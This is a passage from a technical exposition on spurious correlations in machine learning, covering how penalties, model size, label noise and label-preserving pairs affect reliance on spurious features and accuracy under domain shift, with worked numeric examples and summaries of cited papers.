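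| λ | Average core weight | Average spurious weight | C | Excess in-domain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.081 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.144 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.744 |

The in-domain loss is lowest at λ = 0.1, where C is still rising towards its peak at λ = 0.6. Bombari and Mondelli prove more generally that the λ that minimises in-domain test loss lies in a range where C increases with λ. Lowering λ from that value makes the model rely less on the spurious features but predict worse in the training domain.

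C falls again under very strong penalties, but only because all the weights shrink. The ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight keeps rising, from 17% at λ = 0.1 to 77% at λ = 10. If a classifier uses only the sign of the score, its predictions depend on this ratio, so a low C would be misleading.

The effect of a given penalty depends on the covariance of the data. In the small case at λ = 0.6, raising the spurious feature's variance from 1 to 4 with the same correlation raises C from 0.20 to 0.32, and lowering the variance to ¼ reduces C to 0.08. A feature that varies more needs less weight to have the same effect on the score, so using it incurs a smaller penalty. In the high-dimensional setting, Bombari and Mondelli treat such features as simple and describe their simplicity by the spectrum of their covariance matrix (the variances along its principal directions). The variance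 that remains in one set of features after accounting for the other also matters, and it is small when the two sets are strongly correlated.

A model can also act as if it had a ridge penalty when nobody has set one. Bombari and Mondelli study random-features models, in which a fixed random layer transforms the inputs and training adjusts only the final linear layer. They prove that when such a model is over-parameterised, with far more random features than training examples, it behaves like ridge regression on the original inputs with a positive effective penalty. Setting λ to zero therefore doesn't bring C to zero in these models, although it does on average in ordinary linear regression with plenty of data.

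### Larger models and minority groups

In classification, over-parameterisation can also undo a correction for spurious correlations. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues weighted the training examples so that every combination of label and spurious attribute counted equally. They varied the size of the model and measured the error in the group where it was highest.

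One task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities (the CelebA dataset), where hair colour correlates with gender. The smallest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while networks large enough to fit every training example had errors above 60%. The images for the other task, Waterbirds, were made by pasting pictures of water birds and land birds onto water and land backgrounds. A logistic regression on 90 random features had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and every version that fitted all the training data had an error of at least 42.4%. Average error fell as model size increased on both tasks.

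Sagawa and colleagues explain this by how many examples a model has to memorise. In their linear analysis, each example has one core feature, one spurious feature and a long vector of pure noise. Long noise vectors are nearly perpendicular, so adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to the weights corrects that example's score and barely affects any other. Each correction adds roughly the same amount to the squared norm. A separator that relies on the spurious feature must memorise the minority examples, so its squared norm grows with their number. One that relies on a noisy core feature must memorise a fixed fraction of all examples. If the core feature has the same noise as in the running example, it points to the wrong label for 15.9% of them. With 200,000 majority and 100 minority examples, the separator that relies on the core feature must memorise nearly 32,000 examples, compared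 with 100 for the one that relies on the spurious feature.

The largest-margin separator has the smallest norm, so it uses the spurious feature. Sagawa and colleagues prove that its worst-group error is at least ⅔ when the majority outnumbers the minority by at least 2,000 to 1, the spurious feature has little noise and there are enough noise dimensions. Without noise dimensions, reweighted logistic regression can have a worst-group error below ¼ at the same imbalance. Reweighting can't help the over-parameterised model because the largest-margin separator depends only on where the training points are, not on how much each one counts.

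Removing majority examples changes where the training points are. Sagawa and colleagues cut each group in CelebA to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Enlarging the model now lowered the worst-group error, which supports the memorisation account.

This explanation compares norms, as the one for geometric skew does, but the reason that using the core feature requires a larger norm is different. The core feature is always right but sometimes weak in Nagarajan and colleagues' account, whereas it is often wrong in Sagawa and colleagues' account. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious feature needn't be less noisy than the core feature in practice, and that a complex but accurate core feature might lead to the same failure.

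*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) found a similar problem with group DRO, which minimises the training loss of the worst group. Ordinary networks correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in their worst group, but did poorly on that group at test time. Group DRO did no better, because there was almost no training loss left to reduce.

The harm from model size that Sagawa and colleagues report occurs in reweighted models. With ordinary training, they found no harm from size, but worst-group error was high at every size, above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds. Later results are consistent with this. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) tested image and text models of many sizes, using ordinary training without group labels, and found that larger models did no worse on the worst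 group, and sometimes better.

The two papers differ on whether larger models do better under ordinary training. Pham and colleagues report steady gains on Waterbirds from larger pre-trained models. In Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds experiments, making the model larger only added random combinations of the same fixed image features. A larger pre-trained network may supply better core features, which would make the spurious ones less useful. That would explain the disagreement, though neither paper's results establish it.

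### What tuning the penalty can and cannot do

Whether a stronger penalty reduces reliance on a spurious feature depends on why the feature has weight. In the ridge regression above, the penalty creates the spurious weight, so weakening it helps. In the original running example, the core feature is noisy, and logistic regression on unlimited data puts twice as much weight on the spurious feature as on the core one even without a penalty, so weakening a penalty cannot remove this reliance.

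Nagarajan and colleagues recommend a penalty against statistical skew because it greatly speeds up convergence to the largest-margin separator. Adding (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the exponential loss in the four-point case makes the weights converge to a finite solution, but at p = 0.9 the spurious weight in that solution is still 27% of the core weight when λ = 0.01 and 9% when λ = 0.000001. The solution approaches the largest-margin separator only as λ approaches zero. If the data also have a geometric skew, even that separator uses the spurious feature.

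For over-parameterised models, Sagawa and colleagues found that a strong penalty helps only with reweighting. The penalty stops the model from fitting every training example, so the example weights matter again. With both, worst-group error fell on all three of their datasets, but average error rose. At λ = 0.1, a small model still had the lowest worst-group error on CelebA and the synthetic data. At λ = 10, tested only on Waterbirds and the synthetic data, large models seemed to do better than small ones, at least in the range of sizes tested. Without reweighting, worst-group error on Waterbirds and the synthetic data stayed high for every λ they tried, from 10⁻⁹ to 100.

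Practitioners usually choose λ by its loss on held-out data from the training domain. In Bombari and Mondelli's setting, this selects a stronger penalty than the one that would minimise reliance on the spurious features. In Sagawa and colleagues' reweighted models, it selects a penalty too weak for good accuracy on the worst group, because average error was lowest with almost no penalty. Practitioners can't tell from the held-out loss which case applies to them without also measuring the error for each group or testing on data in which the correlation is different.

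## How a shift in the correlation becomes lost accuracy

A spurious feature does not lower accuracy while its correlation with the label holds. In a new domain, the accuracy lost by relying on it depends on how much that correlation changes. We can calculate this loss exactly in the running example.

### Test error in the running example

Least squares and logistic regression both predict the sign of x₁ + 2x₂. Suppose that the spurious feature x₂ equals m·y plus noise in the test domain, with m = 2 as in training if nothing has changed. The score is then (1 + 2m)y plus noise of variance 1 + 4 = 5, and the prediction is wrong when the noise outweighs the first term. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t,

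test error = Φ(−(1 + 2m)/√5).

| m at test | 2 | 1 | 0.62 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 1.3% | 9.0% | 15.9% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 91% |

A predictor that uses only the core feature has an error rate of 15.9% for every m. The trained predictor makes fewer errors than this as long as m is above about 0.62, so it is still more accurate when the correlation falls to half its training strength (m = 1). Below m = −0.5, it does worse than chance.

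The other losses also depend on how wrong the scores are. The squared-error risk of the trained weights is (5/6 − m/3)² + 5/36. As m falls, this risk rises above the core-only risk of 0.5 slightly earlier, at m = 0.70, and reaches 2.39 at m = −2. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. At m = −2 it is about 6.2, compared with 0.36 for the best core-only rule and 0.69 for a predictor that always gives a probability of one half.

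The whole loss in accuracy comes from using weights that suit a different domain. The test domain is no harder than the training domain, because its features are just as informative. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) analyses a Gaussian model with an easy and a hard group, where the spurious feature's mean has the opposite sign in the hard group. The best linear classifier for the easy group has the same error rate as the best one for the hard group. Likewise, at m = −2, classifying by the sign of x₁ − 2x₂ would give an error rate of only 1.3%.

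Sometimes the correlation reverses for only some of the test examples. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines a correlation shift as a change in how often each spurious attribute occurs with each label. The frequency of each label stays the same, as does the distribution of inputs within each combination of label and attribute. Test error is therefore an average of the error rates in these groups, weighted by their new proportions. If a share q of the test examples has m = −2 and the rest have m = 2, the trained predictor's error is about 1.3% plus q times 90 percentage points. It exceeds the core-only error when q is above 16% and the error of random guessing when q is above 54%.

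Yi and colleagues prove that a predictor's risk is the same in all such domains if, for a given label, its output is independent of the spurious attribute. In the running example, setting the weight on x₂ to zero achieves this. They also prove that the predictor with the lowest training risk can be nearly perfect in training and fail after the shift. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports such failures in experiments with artificial shifts. When the spurious correlation was extreme, ordinarily trained models relied on it completely and did worse than chance after it flipped.

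### Pull, switch and failure

Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, shows that training can pull weight towards a spurious feature without the predictor following that feature, and that the predictor can follow it without accuracy collapsing in a new domain. In the paper's model, the core feature Z, the spurious feature S and the label all take the values +1 and −1, with both labels equally likely. S matches the label with probability (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is their correlation. Training can combine several domains, but only their average correlation, ρ_train, affects the weights.

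In the first version of the model, Z always equals the label, as in the four-point dataset in the previous section. If L is the log loss, w_Z and w_S are the two weights and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), then the slope of the loss at w_S = 0 is

∂L/∂w_S = −ρ_train σ(−w_Z).

This is negative whenever ρ_train is positive, so gradient descent increases the spurious weight, as it did there. Li's first theorem states that with 0 < ρ_train < 1 and any positive ridge penalty, the final weights satisfy 0 < w_S < w_Z. The core feature always outweighs the spurious one, so the classifier makes no errors in any domain.

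The proof replaces the weights with u = w_Z + w_S and v = w_Z − w_S. The score in favour of the label is u when the two features agree and v when they disagree. The penalised loss splits into one term for u and one for v, and each term is smallest at a positive value of its variable. Agreeing examples are more common, so u is larger than v at the minimum. The weight w_S = (u − v)/2 is therefore positive, and w_Z exceeds it by v.

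The spurious weight can make the classifier less confident even when it causes no mistakes. The average score in favour of the correct label is w_Z + ρ_test w_S, so a negative test correlation lowers it.

In the second version, Z is unreliable as well. It matches the label with probability (1 + γ)/2, and its errors are independent of those in S. Following Z gives an error rate of (1 − γ)/2 everywhere, while following S gives (1 − ρ)/2 in a domain with correlation ρ. The second theorem says that if ρ_train > γ, ridge-penalised logistic regression predicts S for every input. Compared with following Z, its test error is then higher by

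(γ − ρ_test)/2.

This difference is positive only if ρ_test < γ, and the error exceeds one half only if ρ_test < 0. A statement about training can't establish either condition.

The switch happens at ρ_train = γ whatever the penalty, because exchanging the core weight w_Z and the spurious weight w_S leaves the penalty unchanged and lowers the training loss by (ρ_train − γ)(w_Z − w_S)/2. When ρ_train > γ, the exchange therefore improves any solution in which the core weight is larger.

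Li illustrates the result with γ = 0.55 and ρ_train = 0.80. Without a penalty, the logistic weights would be ln(1.55/0.45) = 1.24 on the core feature and ln(1.8/0.2) = 2.20 on the spurious one. The formulas give the following error rates.

| Domain | Correlation of S with the label | Trained predictor | Following Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.80 | 10% | 22.5% |
| Test, slightly weaker correlation | 0.70 | 15% | 22.5% |
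| Test, reversed correlation | −0.30 | 65% | 22.5% |

The same trained predictor is more accurate than the core rule in one test domain and less accurate than a coin toss in the other. To predict whether a model that relies on a shortcut will fail, one therefore needs to know something about the domain where people will use it.

The switch is sharp because both features are binary, so when they disagree, the one with the larger weight always determines the prediction. In the Gaussian example, a strong reading of the core feature can outweigh a weak reading of the spurious one, so predictions change gradually with the weights. The core feature also keeps the trained predictor above chance until m falls below −0.5, rather than 0. Li checks the formulas only on synthetic data and does not offer them as evidence about benchmarks.

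### When in-domain and test accuracy rise together

In-domain accuracy is accuracy on new examples from the training domain. Whether a gain in it carries over to another domain depends on what produced the gain. In the running example, predictors that differ only in r, the spurious weight divided by the core weight, have test accuracy Φ((1 + mr)/√(1 + r²)).

| r | In-domain accuracy (m = 2) | Test accuracy, weaker correlation (m = 1) | Test accuracy, reversed correlation (m = −2) |
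|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 96.3% | 91.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 98.3% | 92.1% | 24.0% |
| 2 | 98.7% | 91.0% | 9.0% |

In-domain accuracy peaks at r = 2, and for any positive m, test accuracy peaks at r = m. If the correlation is weaker at test, so that m lies between 0 and 2, both accuracies rise until r reaches m. Test accuracy then falls while in-domain accuracy keeps rising until r = 2. If the correlation is reversed at test, every gain in in-domain accuracy comes with a loss in test accuracy.

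Many experiments have found only the first pattern. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that in-domain and test accuracy rise together across a wide range of models and several kinds of shift. The relation is close to a straight line after a probit transformation, which converts each accuracy into a number of standard deviations (84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2).

The paper reproduces this line in a Gaussian model with many features. The change of domain multiplies all the feature means by one factor and the noise by another, and moves the means in a random direction. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any weights chosen beforehand. The move therefore hardly changes the scores, so the main effect comes from the rescaling, which multiplies every predictor's probit accuracy by roughly the same number. If that number is 0.7, predictors with in-domain accuracies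 of 84.1% and 97.7% have accuracies of 75.8% and 91.9% in the new domain.

A reversed spurious correlation violates the assumption that the direction of the shift is independent of the model's weights, because it moves a feature that has a large weight due to its relation to the label. *Accuracy on the Line* also finds that the linear relation between accuracy before and after a shift can break down when the covariance of the noise changes. For models trained on CIFAR-10, a straight line explained 44% of the variation in test accuracy when the test images had equal, independent noise in every pixel, and 93% when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

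Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that earlier studies missed negative relations between performance in the training domain and in new domains, partly because of the models they compared. They prove that adding a spurious feature to a linear regression can lower squared error in the training domain and raise it in the test domain if the feature's relation to the label changes enough. They then looked for the same trade-off in Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from several hospitals.

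Teney and colleagues took ten pretrained networks and retrained only the last linear layer of each, using ten random seeds and between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, test accuracy fell as in-domain accuracy rose, though in-domain accuracy varied little. The pattern became clearer when they trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty that encouraged each to use different features. Among these models, test accuracy first rose with in-domain accuracy and then fell. The negative pattern disappeared when they kept only the models trained for ten passes without the penalty and plotted all the networks together.

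Teney and colleagues also found negative relations between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets. On Waterbirds, the training pass with the highest in-domain accuracy had lower test accuracy than another pass. These examples show that the trade-off occurs but not how common it is, as the researchers acknowledge.

A positive relation might also reflect the choice of test data. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* argues that a test domain reveals reliance on non-causal features if their correlation with the label reverses or their signal becomes weak enough relative to the noise. In the table above, a test domain with m = −2 would reveal this reliance, whereas relying on these features would mostly raise accuracy at m = 1. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization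 Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, conclude that most leading benchmarks still show the positive relation and so are poor tests of robustness to spurious correlations.

Average accuracy can hide the damage even on a suitable test set. Suppose that 10% of the test examples are reversed, with m = −2, and the rest have m = 2. Raising r from 0 to 0.5 improves overall accuracy from 84.1% to 91.7%, but accuracy on the reversed examples falls to 50%. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a search for such groups in existing benchmarks. It found subsets, sometimes more than half of the test set, in which higher in-domain accuracy predicted lower test accuracy. Some could arise by chance because the method looks for this pattern, but the researchers describe the examples in them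 as semantically coherent.

### Wrong labels and nuisance features

A feature can also cause this negative relation without being correlated with the correct label in the training domain. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studies classifiers that have many such nuisance features and are trained on data with some wrong labels. In the paper's linear model, the other features determine the correct label exactly, and the change of domain adds a random shift only to the nuisance features.

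A classifier that fits every training example also fits any wrong labels. The core features point to the correct labels, so the classifier must memorise the exceptions through nuisance features. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for the smallest-norm linear fit, showing that at least one nuisance weight is likely to be large if the label noise meets a certain condition.

Their lower bound on test error starts from the trained weights. Let k be the number of nuisance features with nonzero weight. The theorem has three conditions:

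1. The sizes of these k weights lie between τ and M.
2. The average shift pushes against the weights, lowering the score by at least a for each unit of total nuisance weight.
3. No example that the classifier labels positive has a score above C, and C is less than kτa.

The shift then lowers scores by at least kτa on average. If σ bounds the random variation of the shift in each feature, the variation in the score is at most σM√k. For a correctly classified positive example,

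probability of an error after the shift ≥ 1 − exp[−(kτa − C)²/(2kσ²M²)].

The average push grows in proportion to k, but the random variation grows only with the square root of k. With τ = M = 0.1, a = 0.25, C = 1 and σ = 1, the lower bound on the error probability is zero at k = 40, where the push only equals the largest score. It rises to 68% at k = 100 and 98% at k = 200. If only some examples have small scores, a more general version scales the bound by their share.

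Sanyal and colleagues tested the theory by fitting logistic regressions, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, to data with one informative feature and 299 nuisance features. With correct labels, larger training sets improved both in-domain and test accuracy. With 20% of the labels flipped, larger training sets still improved in-domain accuracy but lowered test accuracy. The larger sets contained more wrong labels, which led the classifiers to use more nuisance features and give them larger weights. Stronger penalties improved both accuracies, but at every penalty strength, larger noisy training sets gave lower test accuracy.

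For this experiment, Sanyal and colleagues built a separate and unusually unfavourable test shift for each trained model, moving the nuisance features by an average of 0.25 against the signs of their weights. This satisfies the second condition by design, whereas a real change of domain doesn't adapt to a model's weights. When they varied the angle between the shift and the weights, the negative relation was strongest for a shift directly opposed to the weights and became positive as the angle approached 90°. A random shift in 299 dimensions would usually be close to 90°, as in the Gaussian model of *Accuracy on the Line*. The experiment therefore shows how much damage an unfavourable shift can do, but not that such shifts are common.

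Each of their image experiments uses the same shift for every model. In one, networks were trained on satellite images whose geographic region matched the label 90% of the time, then tested on images from a later period. Across more than 400 networks, higher in-domain accuracy went with higher test accuracy when the labels were correct. With a label noise rate of 0.5, this relation reversed among the networks that fitted every training label. It was still positive, though weaker than with correct labels, among networks that had not fitted all the noisy labels because of early stopping, stronger penalties or smaller size.

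The other image experiment used coloured handwritten digits. Colour matched the label in only 10% of the test data, yet accuracy in the training domains and accuracy in the test domain still rose together when label noise was low. They moved in opposite directions when it was high. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that a spurious correlation without label noise wasn't enough to produce the negative relation in these datasets. But the colour correlation in training was weak. Colour matched the label in 35% of one training domain and 70% of the other, which averages to 52.5%, or a correlation of only 0.05. The running example has no wrong labels, but its spurious correlation is strong enough to make the accuracies move in opposite directions when it reverses.

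### Why more data need not help

More training data from the same source brings the fitted weights closer to the best weights for that source. In the running example, those weights give a 91% error rate at m = −2, so a larger sample makes this outcome more certain. Li shows that when ρ_train > γ, a learner choosing between following Z and following S will choose S with probability at least 1 − exp[−n(ρ_train − γ)²/8], where n is the number of training examples. For γ = 0.55 and ρ_train = 0.80, this lower bound is 54% at 100 examples and 99% at 600.

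More data can help when the spurious weight comes from a small sample, as with the 20 examples in the previous section that happened to include no contradictions. More data doesn't change a correlation that exists in the source. Teney and colleagues point out that a larger sample covers more combinations of object class and background, but just as unevenly.

The composition of the data matters more. Replacing 10% of the training data with examples from the test domain with m = −2 changes the least-squares weights to 0.33 on the core feature and 0.22 on the spurious one. The error rate falls from 91% to 60% in the test domain and rises from 1.3% to 2.7% in the original training domain.

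## How label-preserving pairs remove a spurious direction

More data from the training domain doesn't remove the spurious weight in the running example. Label-preserving pairs can remove it, because they show which changes to an input should leave the prediction alone. There are three ways to use this information in training:

1. Augmentation adds the edited member of each pair to the training set, with the original's label, and trains as usual.
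2. A penalty adds a term to the loss that grows with the difference between the two predictions.
3. A constraint allows only weights that give both members the same prediction.

For a linear predictor, the constraint is θ·δ = 0, where δ is the difference between the pair's two inputs. Adding any multiple of δ to any input x then leaves the score unchanged, because θ·(x + tδ) = θ·x. So if changing the background moves every animal's input in the same direction, a pair made from one cow is enough to keep that change from affecting the prediction for any animal. A nonlinear model could give the two members of the pair equal scores and still respond to the background everywhere else.

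With d features, the weight vectors that satisfy one such equation form a space of d − 1 dimensions, so one exact pair removes one direction. A further pair removes another direction only if its difference is not a linear combination of the earlier differences, so ten pairs that all shift the input along the same line remove only one direction.

The spurious direction can be a combination of features. Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2020), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, give an example in which the label depends only on whether a hidden quantity x_c is positive. The predictor sees x₁ = x_c + α and x₂ = α, where α is 1 in one training domain, 2 in the other and 0 at test. They choose the distribution of x_c so that, within each class, x₁ has the same distribution in both training domains. The rule "x₁ is at least 1.5" then makes no training errors, but its test accuracy is 62.5%.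 The same object seen in both training domains gives the pair difference (1, 1). The constraint is then θ₁ + θ₂ = 0, which leaves only multiples of x₁ − x₂. That difference equals x_c, so it classifies every test example correctly, but computing it requires both features.

### Added copies and a single constraint

In the running example, an edit changes the spurious feature from 2y plus noise to −2y plus the same noise. Suppose we edit a share q of the training examples and add the copies to the originals. The average of x₂y is 2 in the originals and −2 in the copies, so in the combined data it is

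c = 2(1 − q)/(1 + q).

The normal equations become 2θ₁ + cθ₂ = 1 and cθ₁ + 5θ₂ = c, with the solution

θ₁ = (5 − c²)/(10 − c²), θ₂ = c/(10 − c²).

| Share of examples with a copy, q | Core weight | Spurious weight | Error, training domain | Error, test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 1.3% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 2.4% | 63% |
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 5.6% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 10.0% | 24% |
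| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |

The spurious weight reaches zero only when every example has a copy. The constraint gives the same weights with a single pair, whose difference is (0, 4), however large the training set is. Either way, the error is 15.9% in both domains, compared with 1.3% for ordinary training in the training domain.

Augmentation is weaker because it works only by changing the correlation in the combined data, and a few copies hardly change it. Some edits don't change it at all. Suppose the edit redraws the spurious feature's noise but keeps its average at 2y, as when someone replaces one patch of grass with another. Then c stays at 2, and the weights stay at 1/6 and 1/3 even if every example has a copy. The pair difference still points along the spurious feature, so the constraint removes the spurious weight as before.

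### The conditional variance penalty

The penalty lies between these two. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, put training examples in the same group if they share a label and an identity, such as several photographs of one person. They then minimise

average loss + λ × average variance of the predictions within a group.

Examples without a known partner contribute only to the loss. For a pair with predictions f and f′, the variance is (f − f′)²/4, which is (θ·δ)²/4 for a linear predictor. With exact pairs and the average taken over the pairs, the penalty in the running example is 4λθ₂², and the least-squares spurious weight becomes

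θ₂ = 1/(3 + 4λ).

Test error falls to 43% at λ = 1, 18% at λ = 10 and 16.1% at λ = 100. The weights match those from the constraint only in the limit as λ goes to infinity. The effect of a finite λ also depends on the length of δ, so a pair that differs only slightly in the spurious feature has little influence. The constraint depends only on the direction of δ.

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen compared augmentation and the penalty on the same pairs by training networks to detect glasses in photographs of faces. They lowered the image quality of the training photographs that showed glasses. An ordinary network had an error of 2% when the test photographs followed this pattern and 65% when they reversed it. They then made copies of 5,000 photographs with glasses, drawing the image quality of each copy from the same low range. Adding the copies to the training set left the error about the same,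 as the calculation with c = 2 would suggest. Penalising differences between the predictions within each pair reduced the error on the reversed test set to 13%.

In another test, they added grey copies of 250 elephant photographs to a training set of elephants and horses. Since elephants are already grey, the copies did not weaken the correlation between colour and animal. The ordinary network's error was 24% on unaltered test photographs and just over 50% on photographs with changed colours. With the penalty, the error was about 30% on both, so the penalty again lowered accuracy somewhat where the correlation held.

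Grouped images should share the object's identity as well as its label. When Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen grouped photographs only by label in a third task, the penalty gave no improvement on the reversed test set. Each of these groups contains many different people, so the penalty discourages the network from using any differences between those people, including differences in core features.

Their theory covers logistic regression in which the spurious features enter the input linearly and can shift by any amount. Ordinary training then produces a predictor with infinite worst-case loss, because if it puts any weight on a spurious direction, a large enough shift can make its score arbitrarily wrong. As λ and the sample size go to infinity, the penalised predictor's worst-case loss approaches the lowest that any weights can achieve. The proof requires at least as many pairs as there are spurious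 dimensions, which fits the rule that one pair removes one direction.

For smaller shifts, a finite penalty is enough. Here the theorem uses the standard deviation of the loss within each group instead of the variance of the predictions. If ξ bounds the size of the shift, measured relative to how much the spurious features already vary within groups, then the worst-case loss is approximately

training loss + √ξ × average standard deviation of the loss within a group.

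The appropriate λ is therefore √ξ, and choosing it means guessing how far the spurious features will shift. The approximation holds only when the shift and the variation within groups are both small.

In practice, nobody knows ξ. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen suggest choosing the largest λ that doesn't considerably raise the loss on validation data. In the running example, this rule would probably choose too small a λ. At λ = 1, the error in the training domain has already risen from 1.3% to 4.7%, while the test error is still 43%.

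### Augmentation with random noise

Another kind of augmentation adds random noise to the spurious features of every example. Under squared error, this is equivalent to a penalty. If the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of everything else, then

E[(y − θ·(x + ε))²] = E[(y − θ·x)²] + E[(θ·ε)²].

The last term penalises weight in the directions that the noise disturbs. In the running example, adding noise of variance v to the spurious feature changes its weight to 1/(3 + v), the same weight that the penalty gives with λ = v/4.

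Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, analyse such noise in linear regression with a hidden confounder, a variable that affects both the features and the outcome. Let x be the feature vector and f the vector of the features' true causal effects on the outcome. An augmentation is outcome-invariant if it never changes f·x. The paper measures a fitted predictor by its causal excess risk, which is how much its squared error exceeds f's when somebody sets the features independently of the confounder.

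For a linear Gaussian model with unlimited data, Akbar and colleagues prove that outcome-invariant augmentation never increases this excess risk, and lowers it unless the noise is perpendicular to the direction in which the features correlate with the unexplained part of the outcome. Adding noise to irrelevant features that don't correlate with the confounder therefore leaves the risk unchanged.

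A small example shows how much the theorem guarantees. Let C be the confounder, let x₁ and x₂ each equal C plus its own noise term, and let the outcome be x₁ + C, where C and both noise terms have variance 1. The true effects of x₁ and x₂ on the outcome are 1 and 0. Because x₂ has no effect, we may add noise to it but not to x₁.

| Variance of the noise added to x₂ | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Causal excess risk |
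|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Unlimited | 1.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Augmentation removes the spurious weight on x₂, but it moves the weight on x₁ further from its true value of 1, because x₁ is now the only proxy for the confounder. This reduces the total error here but doesn't recover the causal effects, and Akbar and colleagues don't claim that augmentation does so in general.

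They also propose a stronger method based on instrumental variables. In econometrics, an instrument is a source of variation in the features that is unrelated to the confounder and affects the outcome only through the features. The random values used for augmentation have these properties but, unlike a true instrument, carry no information about the outcome. The method therefore adds the instrumental-variable loss to α times the ordinary loss on the augmented data. In the linear model, this has the same effect as multiplying the variance of the added noise by 1 + 1/α. Akbar and colleagues prove that the method is equivalent to training against the worst augmentation up to a limit set by α, and that its causal excess risk is never higher than that of plain augmentation. In the small case, noise of variance 1 and α = 1/9 would reduce the excess risk from 0.56 to about 0.50.

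These guarantees require the augmentation to leave f·x exactly unchanged. The paper's simulations test a favourable case, with 32 features and noise added in all 31 directions that don't affect the outcome, which determines f up to a scale factor. Even then, with 2,048 examples, intermediate values of α worked best, although in theory very small values are better with unlimited data.

The theorem concerns causal effects rather than accuracy in general. In the running example, the label causes both features, so neither feature affects the label and f is zero. A predictor with zero weights would have no causal excess risk but would be useless for classification. The example therefore needs pairs that distinguish the features by whether their relation to the label is stable.

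### Where pairs come from

How to obtain pairs depends on what people know about the spurious features. Bai and colleagues distinguish four levels of knowledge. At the highest level, people can express the irrelevant changes mathematically and build them into the model, as chemists have done with the symmetries of molecules, so they don't need pairs. At the next level, an expert can name the irrelevant features but can't express them as an equation. For example, a radiologist knows that a fluid line in a chest x-ray shouldn't affect a cancer diagnosis, so a hospital could collect images with and without the line, or edit it out. Other pairs at this level come from changing the background of a photograph or from standard operations such as rotating an image.

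At a lower level of knowledge, people know only that whatever differs between two settings is irrelevant to the label. For example, laboratories can put the same specimen under two similar microscopes without knowing how the images will differ. The difference between the paired images is then the effect of the instrument. With no knowledge at all, people have no basis for collecting or editing pairs.

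Pairing different photographs of the same person also requires no list of spurious features, but the photographs differ in many ways at once. When Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen applied the penalty to such pairs in the glasses experiment, error on the reversed test set was 28%, compared with 13% when they used edited copies that differed only in image quality.

If a dataset has no pairs, an algorithm can try to find approximate ones. Mahajan and colleagues extend the causal model of Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen to several domains. They start from the ideal case, in which the data records which inputs show the same object. A network computes an internal representation of each input, and the training objective penalises the distance between representations of the same object in different domains. This is stricter than requiring equal predictions, since two different representations can lead to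 the same score. The classification loss is still necessary, because without it the network could make the penalty zero by giving every input the same representation.

Their algorithm for unknown objects, MatchDG, works in two phases:

1. It matches each input with a random input of the same class from another domain. It then trains a representation that brings matched inputs together and pushes inputs of different classes apart. At regular intervals, it replaces each match with the nearest input of the same class from another domain.
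2. It computes the matches again from the finished representation and trains a classifier with the distance penalty on those pairs.

MatchDG assumes that two inputs of the same class have more similar core features than two inputs of different classes. This assumption doesn't guarantee that the nearest input shows the same object. Mahajan and colleagues checked the matches on images they had rotated by different angles, for which they knew the true pairs. About 29% of the matches were correct for handwritten digits and 18% for pictures of clothing.

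Incorrect matches reduce the benefit. When digits were rotated by 30° and 45° in training and by 0° and 90° at test, accuracy was 59.7% with ordinary training, 63.8% with random matches within a class, 69.7% with MatchDG and 80.4% with the true pairs. A variant of MatchDG, MDGHybrid, also uses pairs of original and augmented images, which are certain to match.

### Removing a direction with noisy pairs

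Even carefully collected pairs are rarely exact. A patient may move between two x-rays, or an edit to the background may also change the edge of the animal. The two inputs then differ slightly in their core features, so requiring exactly equal predictions on many such pairs can remove core information.

Two noisy pairs are enough to cause this in the running example. Suppose that the edits change the core feature by 0.3 in one pair and by −0.2 in the other, so that the differences are (0.3, 4) and (−0.2, 4). Exact equality requires

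0.3θ₁ + 4θ₂ = 0 and −0.2θ₁ + 4θ₂ = 0.

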